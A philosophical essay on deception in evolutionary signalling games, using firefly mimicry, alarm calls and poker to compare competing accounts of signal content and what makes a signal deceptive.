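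Carson and Mahon's distinction is therefore worth keeping, but it is doubtful that the predator merely withholds information when she flashes. Merely keeping a male ignorant leaves him as he was. Before the flash, the male did not know what was in the patch and would have stayed away. The flash makes him approach. A predator who sat in the dark and seized passing males would also profit from their ignorance, but she would do nothing to make approaching look worthwhile.

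Fallis and Lewis could reply that a true statement can also make a bad act look worthwhile, and that they read the flash as such a statement, meaning "there is either a mate or a predator here." Comparing probabilities cannot settle whether the flash means this.

### A fair code that misleads

Even after choosing a measure, a set of states and a baseline, one may doubt whether to judge signals individually. Martínez argues that sender and receiver together build a code, which leads from states to acts, and that the code as a whole serves or harms their interests. Signals that fit Skyrms's definition of deception can belong to a code that treats both sides fairly, so he thinks calling them manipulation is misleading. He does not dispute that the definition captures much of what people mean by deception.

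He uses the game with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. If terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, females get 10 on average and males about 8.7. At another equilibrium, which is the best one for the males, they get 10 and the females only about 4.7. Martínez describes a compromise halfway between the two, in which the types of female go to the three places at these rates:

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
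|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Amphibious | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Purely aquatic | 0 | 100% | 0 |

This can happen if each place has its own signal and the male follows it. Females then get about 7.3 on average and males about 9.3. Both do better than they would without signals, when males would take every female to the water and the averages would be 4 for females and 6.7 for males.

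Yet some of the signals in this code mislead. When an amphibious female sends the signal for the beach, the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3, because terrestrial females send that signal more often. Martínez gets the same result with the logarithmic and Brier rules, so it does not depend on Skyrms's faulty test. The amphibious female also benefits, as she did from the shared signal. So the signal counts as deceptive, although it belongs to a code that an impartial designer might have chosen for both of them. Martínez says that if the female is manipulating the male, he must be manipulating her to the same extent, by choosing the water so often when she would prefer the beach.

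Martínez acknowledges that the compromise in this example is not an equilibrium. If males follow the signals, a terrestrial female does better by always sending the signal for the beach, so selection would not keep the code in place. The code would need some outside agreement or enforcement, which people can sometimes provide but fireflies cannot.

*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. Its example is a hypothetical health agency that advises people not to buy masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. The advice may work well for everybody as a code that leads from states to acts. But signals designed to describe the world differ from signals designed to control what others do, and people who took the advice as information about masks would be wrong about how to protect themselves. A reader replies that the agency would also lose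 credibility, which a model of a single encounter leaves out.

Martínez's argument shows that a misleading signal which benefits its sender need not exploit the receiver, but it applies less well to the predatory firefly. A male earns 9.4 on average from an amphibious female under the compromise, so he is better off for having met her even though some of her signals mislead him. A male who follows a predator's flash loses 9, and he would do better to stay away than to accept any compromise with the predator.

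## Deciding what the signal says and whether it is false

Fallis and Lewis (2019) read the predator's flash as meaning "there is either a mate or a predator here", which is true. Other philosophers hold that it means "a mate is here". On that reading, the flash is false whenever a predator gives it, however well males allow for predators.

Anyone who gives this reply needs a reason to prefer one reading to the other, since no dictionary settles what a firefly's flash means. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* asks whether, once males have adjusted, people should stop calling the flash a mating signal and call it a mating or prey-luring signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that the same policy would make it impossible for people to say anything false. "This is a genuine Rolex" would mean that the watch is genuine or that the vendor wants to pass it off as genuine, so a vendor passing off a fake would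 be saying something true. Their objection is a good reason to want another theory of content, but it does not provide that theory.

### Why content read off actual use is never false

Skyrms represents a signal's informational content as a list of the changes in each state's probability, measured in bits. For the flash at equilibrium, the entries are 1 for a mate, 1 for a predator and minus infinity for an empty patch, because the flash rules that state out. Skyrms then takes the propositional content to be that one of the remaining states obtains, which here means that a mate or a predator is present.

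Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that no signal can be false on this view. For a predator's flash to be false, two conditions would have to hold:

1. The content of the flash excludes "predator". This requires P(predator | flash) = 0. Skyrms treats these probabilities as frequencies, so it means that no predator ever flashes.
2. A predator flashes at least once.

The conditions contradict each other, and the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to fireflies. A signal's content rules out a state only if nobody ever sends the signal in that state, so nobody can ever send a false signal.

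Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of error, and it already affected Fred Dretske's theory, which Skyrms built on. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. If the alarm means whatever it reliably goes with, it means "leopard or cheetah", and the monkey has made no mistake.

Letting a signal's content exclude any state whose probability falls below some low threshold, say 1%, would not help with the fireflies, since a third of the flashes come from predators. Birch also objects to this rule in general, using Dretske's principle that a signal carrying two pieces of information should also carry their conjunction. If a signal left 200 states equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.5%, so the signal would exclude each state and, by that principle, every possibility.

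### The nearest separating equilibrium

Many philosophers explain false representations as malfunctions. On this view, the leopard alarm has the function of indicating leopards, and something has gone wrong when a monkey gives it in response to a cheetah. Birch thinks this explanation suits errors of perception better than deceptive signals, because a *Photuris* female who lures a male is working as she should.

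Birch proposes instead that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. If the game has such an equilibrium, the nearest is the one closest to the population's current behavior. If it has none, the nearest is the one that could be created with the smallest change in costs and benefits.

His example is a version of the game in which a child signals to a parent that it needs food. Let b be the benefit of food to a healthy child, d the cost to the parent, r how closely they are related, and c the cost of signalling. A healthy child shares in the parent's loss to the degree r, so it gains by signalling falsely if

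b − r × d > c.

The partly honest equilibrium, at which some healthy children signal, exists only under this condition. If b is 0.5, d is 0.4, r is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the left side is 0.3, and healthy children gain by signalling. If the cost of signalling rose from 0.2 to 0.3, they would no longer gain, and a fully honest equilibrium, at which only needy children signal, could exist. So the signal means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy child sends it. An equilibrium at which only healthy children signal and the parent feeds those that keep quiet is also possible, but it would take a much larger change.

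For the firefly, the obvious change is to add a penalty for imitation. A predator gains 3 by luring a male, so a penalty of just over 3 would stop her flashing. Only mates would then flash, so the flash's content is "mate" and the predator's flash in the actual forest is false, however cautious the male is there.

Strictly, though, a separating equilibrium needs a signal for every state, and this game has three states and two signals. If predators stopped flashing, a dark patch could contain a predator or be empty. A separating equilibrium would require adding a signal or counting those two states as one.

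Merging states is risky. If we also merged "mate" and "predator" into a single state, "a female firefly is here", the forest would already be at a separating equilibrium, because every female flashes and no empty patch does. Every flash would then be true, including the predators'. Birch calls this the partition problem and says he has no solution. He considers merging states only if they have the same payoffs in all circumstances. That would keep mates and predators apart, since approaching a mate has a payoff of 6 for the male and approaching a predator has a payoff of −9. But payoffs in nature depend on countless small differences, so by this rule few populations would come close to a separating equilibrium.

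### Contexts of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett avoid using a hypothetical equilibrium where they can. They look for actual encounters in which sender and receiver want the same thing, and infer the signal's content from how senders use it there. In the forest of 600 patches, this means setting aside the 100 that hold predators. In the other 500, all 200 flashes come from mates. The flash therefore means that a receptive *Photinus* is there, and it keeps this meaning when a predator gives it.

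In the same way, a drongo's alarm means that a predator is near, because that is how drongos use it when they have no food to steal. "Louis Vuitton" does not get its meaning from people who sell plastic copies, even if they use the name more than anyone else. Skyrms and Barrett think dictionary writers tacitly follow this rule.

This improves on Birch's account because one can count encounters of this kind, whereas nobody can observe the nearest equilibrium. The two ideas can also work together. Villagers who have heard too many false alarms may respond sluggishly to "wolf" even when a shepherd with no wish to fool them has seen a wolf. As long as their behaviour stays close to an equilibrium for honest encounters, Skyrms and Barrett take the signal's content from that equilibrium, so "wolf" still means that there is a wolf.

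### What keeps the signal in use

Another approach begins from what signals are for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan looked for a signal's meaning in the reason why it evolved. Peter Godfrey-Smith preferred the reason why it persists now, since signals can change their meaning over time. Shea and colleagues, who include Godfrey-Smith, turn this into a calculation of what they call functional content. It applies to signals at an equilibrium that selection maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to the signal than to some other. The calculation has three steps:

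1. Find the baseline, which is what sender and receiver would get on average if the receiver took the best single act without any signals.
2. For each state in which senders use the signal, find how much each side gains over its baseline. If either side gains nothing, the state gets 0. Otherwise it gets the smaller of the two gains.
3. Multiply each result by the probability of the state after the signal, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

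Without flashes the male would stay away, so the baseline is 0 for everyone.

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the flash | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sender's gain over the baseline | 6 | 3 | no sender |
| Male's gain over the baseline | 6 | −9 | no flash |
| Functional content | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The informational content is thus "mate or predator", but the functional content is "mate". Skyrms and Barrett do a simpler version of this calculation with four states, which are, in order, receptive *Photinus*, uninterested *Photinus*, hungry *Photuris* and uninterested *Photuris*. For the sender and the male separately, they mark each state 1 if the flash brings a benefit and 0 if it does not. The sender's list is (1, 0, 1, 0), because mates and hungry predators both benefit. The male's is (1, 0, 0, 0). They then take the smaller number in each place, which gives (1, 0,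 0, 0), or "I am *Photinus*, ready to mate".

The result depends on requiring that both the sender and the receiver gain. If the sender's list alone set the meaning, the flash would mean "mate or hungry predator" and would always be true. The requirement is well motivated, because predators can benefit from the flash only as long as males respond to it, and males benefit from responding only when the flash comes from a mate.

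Functional content also distinguishes the firefly from the amphibious female who uses the same signal as terrestrial females. A test based only on changes in probability treats the two alike. Whichever type of female sends it, the shared signal gives her 10, against a baseline of 4, and gives the male 8, against a baseline of about 6.7. Its functional content is therefore "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. Shea and colleagues conclude that the amphibious female strategically withholds information without deceiving the male.

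### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts count the predator's flash as false, but they disagree in some other cases. Skyrms and Barrett describe a game with three equally common states in which sender and receiver both gain if the receiver's act matches the state. In one equilibrium with partial pooling, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3 she uses signal 3 in 99% of cases and signal 2 in the rest. After signal 1, the receiver chooses act 1 in 99% of cases and act 2 in the rest. After signal 2 or 3, he chooses act 3.

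In the nearest separating equilibrium, the players use signal 2, which is rarely used in the actual equilibrium, for state 2. On Birch's account, signal 2 therefore means state 2, although the sender actually uses it only in state 3. Skyrms and Barrett find this hard to accept, and they determine the content from the actual equilibrium because the players already have a common interest.

They are only partly right to believe that Shea and colleagues agree with them about this game. Without signals, the receiver would match the state a third of the time. When the sender uses signal 1 in state 2, the receiver matches it only once in a hundred times. Because this is below the baseline, the signal's functional content excludes state 2.

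| | Birch | Skyrms and Barrett | Shea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | state 1 | state 1 or 2 | state 1 |
| Signal 2 | state 2 | state 3 | state 3 |
| Signal 3 | state 3 | state 3 | state 3 |

According to Skyrms and Barrett, no message in this game is false, but on the other two accounts at least a third are, because the sender uses signal 1 every time state 2 comes up. She does this even though she and the receiver want exactly the same thing. Shea and colleagues present their mating game, in which low-quality males sometimes give the display of high-quality ones, as the first of their cases to include a false signal. But by their definition, their version of the game discussed here can include one too.

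The accounts disagree again about Signaling System 1.2, in which 2/9 of amphibious females send the terrestrial signal. In the nearest separating equilibrium, each type sends the signal it already uses most, so on Birch's account the terrestrial signal means "terrestrial" and these amphibious females send it falsely. But males go to the beach after either signal, and both sides then do better than their baselines whether the female is terrestrial or amphibious. The signal's functional content is therefore "terrestrial or amphibious", with weights of 7/9 and 2/9, and it is true whenever it is sent. This supports the earlier doubt about whether there is any deception in System 1.2. Skyrms and Barrett's account gives no clear answer, since only aquatic females want to mate in the same place as the male does.

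### Uses that would undermine the signal

In his review of Skyrms's book, Godfrey-Smith proposed a test for deception that doesn't require an account of what the signal means. A use of a signal is deceptive if making that use more common would undermine the signal. With 200 mates in the forest, males do well to approach flashes as long as no more than 133 predators flash. If there were more predators, males would ignore flashes altogether, but adding mates would never have this effect. The test therefore counts the predator's flash as deceptive and the mate's as honest, even though the males have adjusted.

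The test works less well elsewhere. Fallis and Lewis reject it, and it has problems in their own games. If more than four-fifths of the females who send the shared signal in System 1.1 were amphibious, the male would do better to take them to the water. The amphibious females would then get 2 instead of 10, and the terrestrial ones would get nothing. But too many terrestrial females would also end the arrangement, so the test would count both types as deceivers.

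This test gives reversed results in System 1.2. The misleading use of the terrestrial signal could spread without harming the signal, since even if every amphibious female sent it, the male would still go to the beach after receiving it. But the accurate use would undermine the signal if it spread from the present 7/9 of terrestrial females to more than 8/9, because the male would then do better to take the signal's senders to dry land.

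*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez 2015) raises a different objection, presenting games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent while signals still carry information to the receiver. Alarm calls show how this might happen, since the more an animal would lose by ignoring a true alarm, the more false ones it should tolerate. Godfrey-Smith could answer that each case still has a limit on how frequent deceptive signals can be. But if animals lost nothing by fleeing, there would be no limit, and a caller that sent the others away in order to eat a spare meal itself would count as honest.

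### When most uses are false

None of the three accounts makes a signal's meaning depend on its most common use, which would let a successful liar change it. In Lloyd's count of fireflies, predators gave eleven of the thirteen answers, but wherever males still respond, both sides benefit only in encounters with mates. Skyrms and Barrett note that in some species most alarm calls are false, and Wheeler and Hammerschmidt point out that such systems can be stable.

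There is a limit, which Skyrms and Barrett illustrate with a simulation of monkeys that learn to lie. In the first stage, a sender and a receiver learn an alarm for predators, which are present half the time. In the second, the sender can also recognise a safe chance to lie, which comes up on a quarter of all occasions, and gains if the receiver then flees. Senders usually learned to use these chances, and in about 97% of the runs the receivers still did nearly as well as they could. If a sender took every chance, a third of the alarms would be lies. But when chances to lie were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the meaning of the alarm. (In this model, ignoring a true alarm costs the receiver no more than fleeing from a false one, so it can't tolerate as many lies as a real monkey might.)

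Once males ignored the flash completely, a predator would deceive no one by flashing. The flash would have no functional content, because that content depends on how males respond. Their behaviour towards real mates would also be far from any equilibrium that suits honest encounters, so Skyrms and Barrett would have little basis for assigning the flash a meaning.

Poker is a harder case, because the players never have a common interest. In the game described earlier, the two players' winnings always add up to the same total, so they can't both do better than their baselines in any state. The bet therefore has no functional content, and Skyrms and Barrett grant that their proposal doesn't address meaning where its conditions fail. Birch's account still applies. A successful bluff wins a pot of 1, so an extra cost of 1 for betting a weak hand would make honest betting an equilibrium. On this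 account, the bet therefore means "strong", and a bluff is false. But whether or not the bet has content, the bluff misleads the caller on every measure of inaccuracy and the bettor profits from this, so deception doesn't require false content.

Once the coral snakes had gone from the Sandhills, no local encounter remained in which a banded snake and a predator both gained from the warning. Functional content depends on present benefits to both sides, so the bands would have none. Millikan's original idea handles this case better, because the bands evolved by resembling those of a venomous snake. But we can explain the predators' mistake without deciding what the bands mean. Predators that kept avoiding the bands had not adjusted to the coral snakes' disappearance, so their expectations were wrong.

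### From a false signal to a deceived receiver

Even if a predator's flash is false, it doesn't necessarily deceive the male. An analyst's inflated rating is false too, but a client who corrects for the inflation still forms an accurate belief. Shea and colleagues therefore count a false signal as deceptive only if it also leads the receiver to an act that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. A signal can also deceive without being false. *Deception as mimicry* gives the example of a double bluff, in which a speaker knows that the listener distrusts him, so he truthfully tells her that a road is dangerous to make her think it is safe.

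A male who flies to a predator meets that condition, but the condition concerns what he does and not what he believes. To connect false content with misleading, one could say that a false signal misleads a receiver if it raises his probability for what it falsely says. This gives sensible results in several cases that caused trouble before:

- The predator's flash raises the adjusted male's probability for a mate, so it misleads him.
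- It would do so whatever share of the predators flashed, which is not true under the logarithmic rule.
- The hostile witness who falsely says "south" raises the searcher's probability for south, so she has been misled, although her probability for north also rose.
- A client who reads a 7 as a 5 gives no credence to the share's deserving a 7, so the rating does not mislead him.
- At the top of the scale, a 10 for a share that deserves an 8 does mislead him, because he now thinks it may well deserve a 10.
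- The shared signal of the terrestrial and amphibious females is true on the functional account, so the condition does not apply to it.

A defender of Fallis and Lewis's 2019 view still has a good reply. Suppose a truthful observer told the male, "There is either a mate or a predator here." The male would give a mate a probability of 2/3 and a predator 1/3, and he would approach. The predator's flash produces the same beliefs and the same act. If the flash misleads him and the observer's statement does not, the difference must lie in what the two signals say, since his beliefs are the same. One may doubt that a falsehood leaves a receiver worse informed when he has already corrected for it and believes no more than the truth would have warranted.

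This point has some force, but the male has not corrected for the falsehood as the analyst's client has. The client can undo the exaggeration in each rating because all the ratings are inflated by the same amount. The male can only lower his confidence in all flashes together, which makes him too doubtful of every mate and too trusting of every predator. He still treats each predator as two-thirds likely to be a mate, and this lets her catch and eat him. It seems reasonable to say that he is misled, but that is a further premise, which does not follow from the falsity of the flash.

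### Whether the content is chosen to fit the verdict

Fallis and Lewis changed their minds in 2021. They still grant that the male correctly learns that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic, but they use a new account of propositional content to explain how mimicry nevertheless misleads and deceives him. According to *Deception as mimicry*, they extend this treatment even to insects that look like twigs, by regarding the twigs as "degenerate senders" with constant interests. In 2019, their verdict depended on whether the flash made the male's probabilities less accurate. The flash's effect on those probabilities has not changed, so the new verdict must come from the content they assign to the flash.

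Fallis and Lewis argue that earlier accounts of content give the wrong results about which signals are deceptive, and Birch cites in his account's favour that it makes the healthy child's signal false, as intuition suggests. But an account chosen because it gives certain results cannot be independent evidence for those results. Biologists have no agreed theory of content that could settle the matter. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, observes that most researchers on animal communication fall back on quantitative notions of information when pressed, and that some would rather stop talking about information altogether.

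Shea and colleagues are in a better position, because they say they want a notion of content that is useful for explaining signalling systems rather than one that matches common sense. They then have to accept its odd results, such as false messages between partners who want the same thing. Skyrms and Barrett can also identify a context of common interest from the payoffs alone, before asking what the signal means or whether anyone is deceived.

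Mates and predators differ in how their payoffs depend on each other, whatever one's view of deception. If the 100 predators vanished, males would go on approaching flashes and would earn 6 each time instead of an average of 1. If the 200 mates vanished, approaching a flash would earn −9, and selection would soon end the behavior. The predators' flash works only because mates give the same one, while the mates would do at least as well without the predators. Terrestrial and amphibious females, by contrast, depend on each other equally. If either type vanished, the male would know the remaining female's type, and she would get 2 instead of 10.

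## Judging receivers that have no beliefs

The arguments so far assume that something in the male can be accurate or inaccurate. In 2019 Fallis and Lewis held that the flash brings his probabilities closer to the truth, while their critics reply that it signals that a mate is there. But a firefly may have no beliefs about what is in the vegetation. Selection may have given him only a nervous system that makes him turn towards certain flashes. He would then have no correct expectations that could protect him from deception.

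### Whose probabilities they are

The figures of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator come from counting flashes in an imaginary forest, not from studying a firefly. Skyrms uses population frequencies of this kind. Fallis and Lewis follow him and note that the probabilities need not be the receiver's own degrees of belief. They still describe these as probabilities from the receiver's standpoint, because a sender who has seen the true state could only assign 0 or 1. Birch also says explicitly that the probabilities are objective and that the receiver need not have any degrees of belief. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2023) nevertheless describes his account as one about subjective probabilities.

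The male's "standpoint" therefore depends only on what he can tell apart. He cannot distinguish one patch with a flash from another, and a third of the patches with flashes hold a predator. This is true whatever goes on inside him, so it is also true of a male whose species has only just met the mimic. So if every predator flashes, each false flash brings a gain of one bit by the logarithmic rule, whether or not males have adapted.

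Frequencies can also imply that the flash was misleading when the mimicry began, because few predators flashed. Suppose that only one predator in ten could imitate the flash at that time. In 600 patches, 200 mates and 10 predators would flash, so one flash in 21 would come from a predator. Since one patch in six holds a predator, each false flash would lower the probability of the true state, that a predator is present. This would happen even if the males had adjusted overnight. On this reading, the argument is entirely about how senders behave, and whether the receiver discounts the signal makes no difference.

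One can take account of the receiver by using the probabilities that fit his behaviour, but a firefly's behaviour fits a wide range of them. At the illustrative payoffs, approaching is worthwhile if the probability of a predator is below 2/5, so a male's approach fits any probability in that range. It fits 1/3, which is correct, but also 1/20, which is lower than the prior of 1/6 and would make the flash misleading.

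### A good rule and the male that follows it

The rule that selection has tuned is to approach flashes and ignore dark patches. It persists because it yields an average payoff of 1 per flash over many males and generations. The rule is good for the lineage, but it does not give any individual male an estimate that one flash in three comes from a predator. The same rule would have been best in any forest where predators produced fewer than two in every five flashes, so a male who follows it has no record of how many predators his ancestors met.

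This makes it hard to maintain the contrast between naive and adapted males. Males approached flashes before the predators came, and at these payoffs approaching was still the best they could do afterwards, so selection did not favor a change. A male from the first generation to meet the mimic and one from a thousand generations later could have identical nervous systems. If the flash deceives only the first, the difference cannot lie in the males. Someone who relies on frequencies can accept this, but can no longer say that the later male is not deceived because he knows what to expect.

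The problem is less severe for animals with more varied responses. With the payoffs used earlier for a slow approach on foot, walking is the best policy when predators produce between one in seven and five in eight of the flashes. A male's walking therefore partly reflects the danger his ancestors faced. The case is different for animals that learn. The magpies came to distrust one caller within minutes because of what each bird had heard, so it is natural to say they had expectations.

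If the male has no beliefs, however, the usual complaint against the predator fails, and so does the defence. A bluff lowers a poker player's probability for the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. In the forest crowded with predators, a false flash has a similar effect on the frequencies, but such a male has no beliefs for it to make less accurate. Those who think the predator deceives him need to identify something else that goes wrong.

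### Deception as a function

One proposal is to look at what the flash is for. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define a deceptive state or trait by two conditions:

1. It has the function of causing a misinformative state in the receiver, or of keeping the receiver from acquiring some piece of information.
2. It actually leads to a misinformative state.

A thing's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. In human deception, an intention can take the place of natural selection, so even a lie told only once can have a function.

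The definition does not mention gains or losses, so it allows for white lies. It distinguishes deception from error by the reason a signal exists. A capuchin that gives an alarm because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms its neighbours, but it does not deceive them, since such mistakes are not the reason capuchins have the call.

According to Artiga and Paternotte, the predatory firefly's flash has the function of making males represent a female of their own species. Predatory females that gave the flash caught more food, which explains why the habit persists. The flash would keep this function if males became more cautious or predators became more or less common, as long as it worked often enough for selection to maintain it.

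This reverses the order of events in Fallis and Lewis's 2019 account, where the flash deceived males at first and later stopped. Artiga and Paternotte think a trait needs some history of selection before it can be deceptive. They imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal, and compare this to a collective error. By this reasoning, the first *Photuris* female whose flash happened to resemble a *Photinus* female's did not deceive the male she ate, but her descendants deceive males because selection favored flashes like hers.

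That is odd, since the first victim was no better off than the later ones. It makes more sense if "deceptive" is meant to explain why a trait exists. The required history can be short or unstable. Artiga and Paternotte rely on Godfrey-Smith's view that a trait's function depends on what has recently maintained it, so a signal can have a function even during an arms race.

### What counts as misinformation

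Artiga and Paternotte did not say what a misinformative state is, and Birch objected that the obvious definitions do not work. If the state must be something like a false belief, their definition of deception covers only animals that have such beliefs. If it can be any inner state that lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises that of a false one, their definition covers too much. A sender with too few signals may have to use one signal for two states of the world. Her signal then raises the probability of a false state even if she is informing the receiver as well as she can.

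In a later article, *Deception as mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte reply that the state must have false representational content, meaning it represents the world as being some way it is not. They also drop the clause about keeping the receiver from acquiring information, because hiding the truth is not the same as deceiving. Under the revised definition, a trait deceives if it has the function of causing a false representational state in the receiver by partly copying a model.

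The model is whatever the trait resembles, and the copy works by producing the same state in the receiver that the model would. The model doesn't have to be a real species. One moth caterpillar looks like a snake, but not like any particular species of snake. For a lie, the model is an honest speaker making a true statement.

Monarch and viceroy butterflies show what the change achieves. They look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one learns to avoid both. The sight of a monarch raises the probability that a viceroy is there, which the looser reading would count as misinformation. According to *Deception as mimicry*, the resemblance only keeps the bird from knowing which butterfly it has seen. More viceroys also help monarchs, because birds learn to avoid both faster, whereas more mimicking fireflies would harm real mates by making males stay away.

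The verdict on the butterflies is plausible if the bird's inner state means something like "bad to eat". If it meant "monarch", it would be false whenever a viceroy caused it. The definition therefore needs a theory of what inner states represent.

### How the inner state gets its content

*Deception as mimicry* does not commit itself to one theory, but it gives a simple teleological one as an example. On this theory, a state represents a condition if the animal has a mechanism whose function is to produce the state whenever that condition holds. For the male firefly, one can work out the content as follows:

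1. A flash with the right timing puts the male into some inner state, and that state makes him approach.
2. Males with this mechanism left more offspring because some of their approaches led to mating.
3. On all the occasions when the mechanism helped in this way, a mate was there. Approaches to predators did nothing to spread it.
4. The state therefore represents a mate, and it is false when a predator causes it.

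The bird benefited from avoiding the butterfly whichever species it was, so the bird's state can mean "bad to eat" and be true of both species.

The objection about discounting fails on this theory because a state's content depends on why the response exists, not on how often it succeeds. Even if most flashes came from predators, as in Lloyd's small count, matings alone would explain why males approach. Each predator's flash would still cause a false state, even if the males had no better rule.

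Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* explains Millikan's version of this approach, which is the best known. A frog has a sensory mechanism that produces a state and a motor mechanism that uses that state to snap at prey. The state represents an edible bug, because snapping has its useful effect only when a bug is there. A frog that snaps at a dummy therefore misrepresents the dummy as a bug.

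Applying Millikan's theory to the receiver's inner state instead of the signal avoids a dispute, noted by Withrington, about whether the theory allows a mimic from another species to send a false signal at all, since the mimic has no history of cooperating with the receiver. The male's eyes and wings have always worked together, so this doubt doesn't arise for them.

However, a theory based on benefits can make the content too specific. Karen Neander pointed out that a male hoverfly's mate detector was useful only when it led him to a fertile female that lived long enough to reproduce. On such a theory, the detector would represent "fertile females that will not be eaten soon", although the male cannot recognise either property. For the same reason, an infertile *Photinus* female would cause a false state in the male firefly. She would not be deceiving him, because her flash does not have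 the function of causing a false state. Withrington would fix this by requiring that what a signal or state represents also be among the things that normally cause it.

Neander's own theory is a greater problem for the verdict on the predator, because it ties a state's content to the stimulus. Neander took research on frogs and toads to show that they recognise small moving stimuli rather than prey as such. Similarly, a male firefly's state might represent only a flash of a certain kind after a certain delay. A good mimic produces just such a flash, so his state would be true. *Deception as mimicry* lists Neander's theory among those its definition could use, but this seems too generous if the theory yields such contents.

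Withrington argues that Neander misread the research, since one of the biologists described a toad as interpreting an artificial stimulus as a prey animal. Such descriptions help biologists explain behaviour, and favour "mate" over "flash" as the content of the firefly's state. The argument depends on the assumption that philosophers should take content from biologists' explanations.

### Signals between bacteria

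Skyrms wanted his theory to cover bacteria, and Fallis and Lewis suggest that we might even want to talk about deceiving simple machines. If deception requires a representational state, a bacterium may be impossible to deceive, however much another bacterium gains by sending it the wrong chemical.

*Deception as mimicry* gives two replies. Bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition, in which case the definition can apply to them. If they do not, their signals may merely look deceptive, because they share typical features of deception, such as a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver. The second reply is risky, because a sceptic could also say that fireflies' signals merely look deceptive.

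Birch avoids the difficulty with a definition that does not mention representation. A signal sent in one state of the world is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- It elicits some behaviour in the receiver.
- The receiver behaves in this way because doing so is beneficial in a different state, whose probability the signal raises, and not because it is beneficial in the actual one.
- The signal is part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of what this behaviour brings about in the actual state.

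The firefly's flash meets all the conditions of the definition. Males approach flashes because approaching mates is beneficial, and the flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3. The predator's strategy persists because males come to her. The definition still uses a frequency, but it gives the same result for naive and adapted males. It also excludes the signal that terrestrial and amphibious females share, because the male goes to the beach for what he gains there with both types.

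Birch's main example is the pied babbler, a bird that gives a soft "purr" when it brings food to its young. Nestlings learn to connect the sound with feeding by the age of 14 days, and they learned faster when experimenters played recorded purrs whenever food arrived. After the young leave the nest, adults sometimes purr without food shortly after an alarm call, which leads the fledglings away from a predator. The fledglings come because purrs have meant food. Under Birch's definition this is deception, even though it may save their lives.

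Males that approach on foot complicate both this definition and the teleological theory. Walking would have no advantage without predators, and it spread partly because it helped males that were approaching one. Birch's second condition therefore fails if the behaviour in question is "walking slowly". Similarly, the state that makes the male walk may represent "a mate or a predator", which is true when a predator flashes. A functional account could then agree with Fallis and Lewis's earlier view about these males, even though their behaviour shows that they have adjusted.

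One possible answer is to separate why the male approaches from why he does so slowly. He approaches only because some flashes come from mates, and predators explain only his slowness. He might have one inner state that represents a mate and draws him closer, and another that makes him careful. A predator's flash would then still deceive him by causing the first state when no mate is there. The behaviour alone does not settle whether a firefly's nervous system works this way, so the question needs experiments.

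### Whether belief comes back in

*Deception as mimicry* uses "representational state" for any state that is about some aspect of the world and can be true or accurate. Such a state requires no concepts or sophisticated thought, so attributing one to an insect is a weaker claim than attributing a belief to it. Biologists already speak of prey recognition in frogs.

Vladimir Krstić, another defender of the functional approach, brings belief back more directly. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, he says that people engage in deception if and only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, which he defines as causing a false belief or a less accurate credence. He also uses the predatory firefly as a model for people who deceive without intending to. She flashes because this brings her food, and it brings her food because it misleads the males.

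The firefly is a poor example under that definition of misleading. A male without beliefs or credences cannot be misled. If he has calibrated credences, a predator's flash in the original forest makes them more accurate by the logarithmic rule. The flash misleads him only if it gives him something closer to an outright false belief. "False representational state" is the better wording for this case.

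That wording suits a poker player less well. After a bluff, the caller gives a weak hand a probability of 1/3, which is inaccurate but not false in the way a belief can be. *Deception as mimicry* acknowledges a similar problem with a false weather forecast that only makes people more confident of rain. It suggests that raising the probability of a false representational state might be enough for deception. This would cover bluffs, but it would also bring back something like Skyrms's test, which failed in the shell game. Requiring a function would exclude the shell game, because an empty cup does not have the function of misleading anyone.

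*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* also considers receivers who do have beliefs and know what to expect. A desperate job candidate plays the part of a confident professional. Krstić argues that this can mislead the hiring committee even though they know that interviews are performances, because they cannot know which parts are genuine and the candidate can exploit this. A poker player can likewise double-bluff an opponent who expects a bluff. The argument works because candidates differ in how much they pretend. It would not apply to the stock analysts who all inflate their ratings by two points, since their clients can work out the true value each time.

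### Doing without signals

Krstić goes further in *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception*, arguing that such analyses cannot cover deceivers that send no signal. He prefers the functional analysis to his own earlier one, which treated deception as a form of manipulation, because manipulation still lacks a satisfactory definition. He objects only to using work on signals as a general theory of deception.

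Artiga and Paternotte give examples that a theory of deception would have to cover. A sea dragon looks like seaweed, and some passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs, which discourage butterflies from laying eggs whose larvae would eat the plant. On a common definition, a signal works because the receiver has evolved a response to it. The sea dragon's disguise does not meet this definition, because predators have not evolved a response to it and it succeeds when they fail to react.

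The problem of discounting remains even without signals. If one apparent twig in a thousand is an insect, a bird's best policy may be to ignore them all. Any expectations the bird has can be correct even when it overlooks a meal. On the functional analysis, deception depends on whether the insect's shape has the function of making the bird represent a twig.

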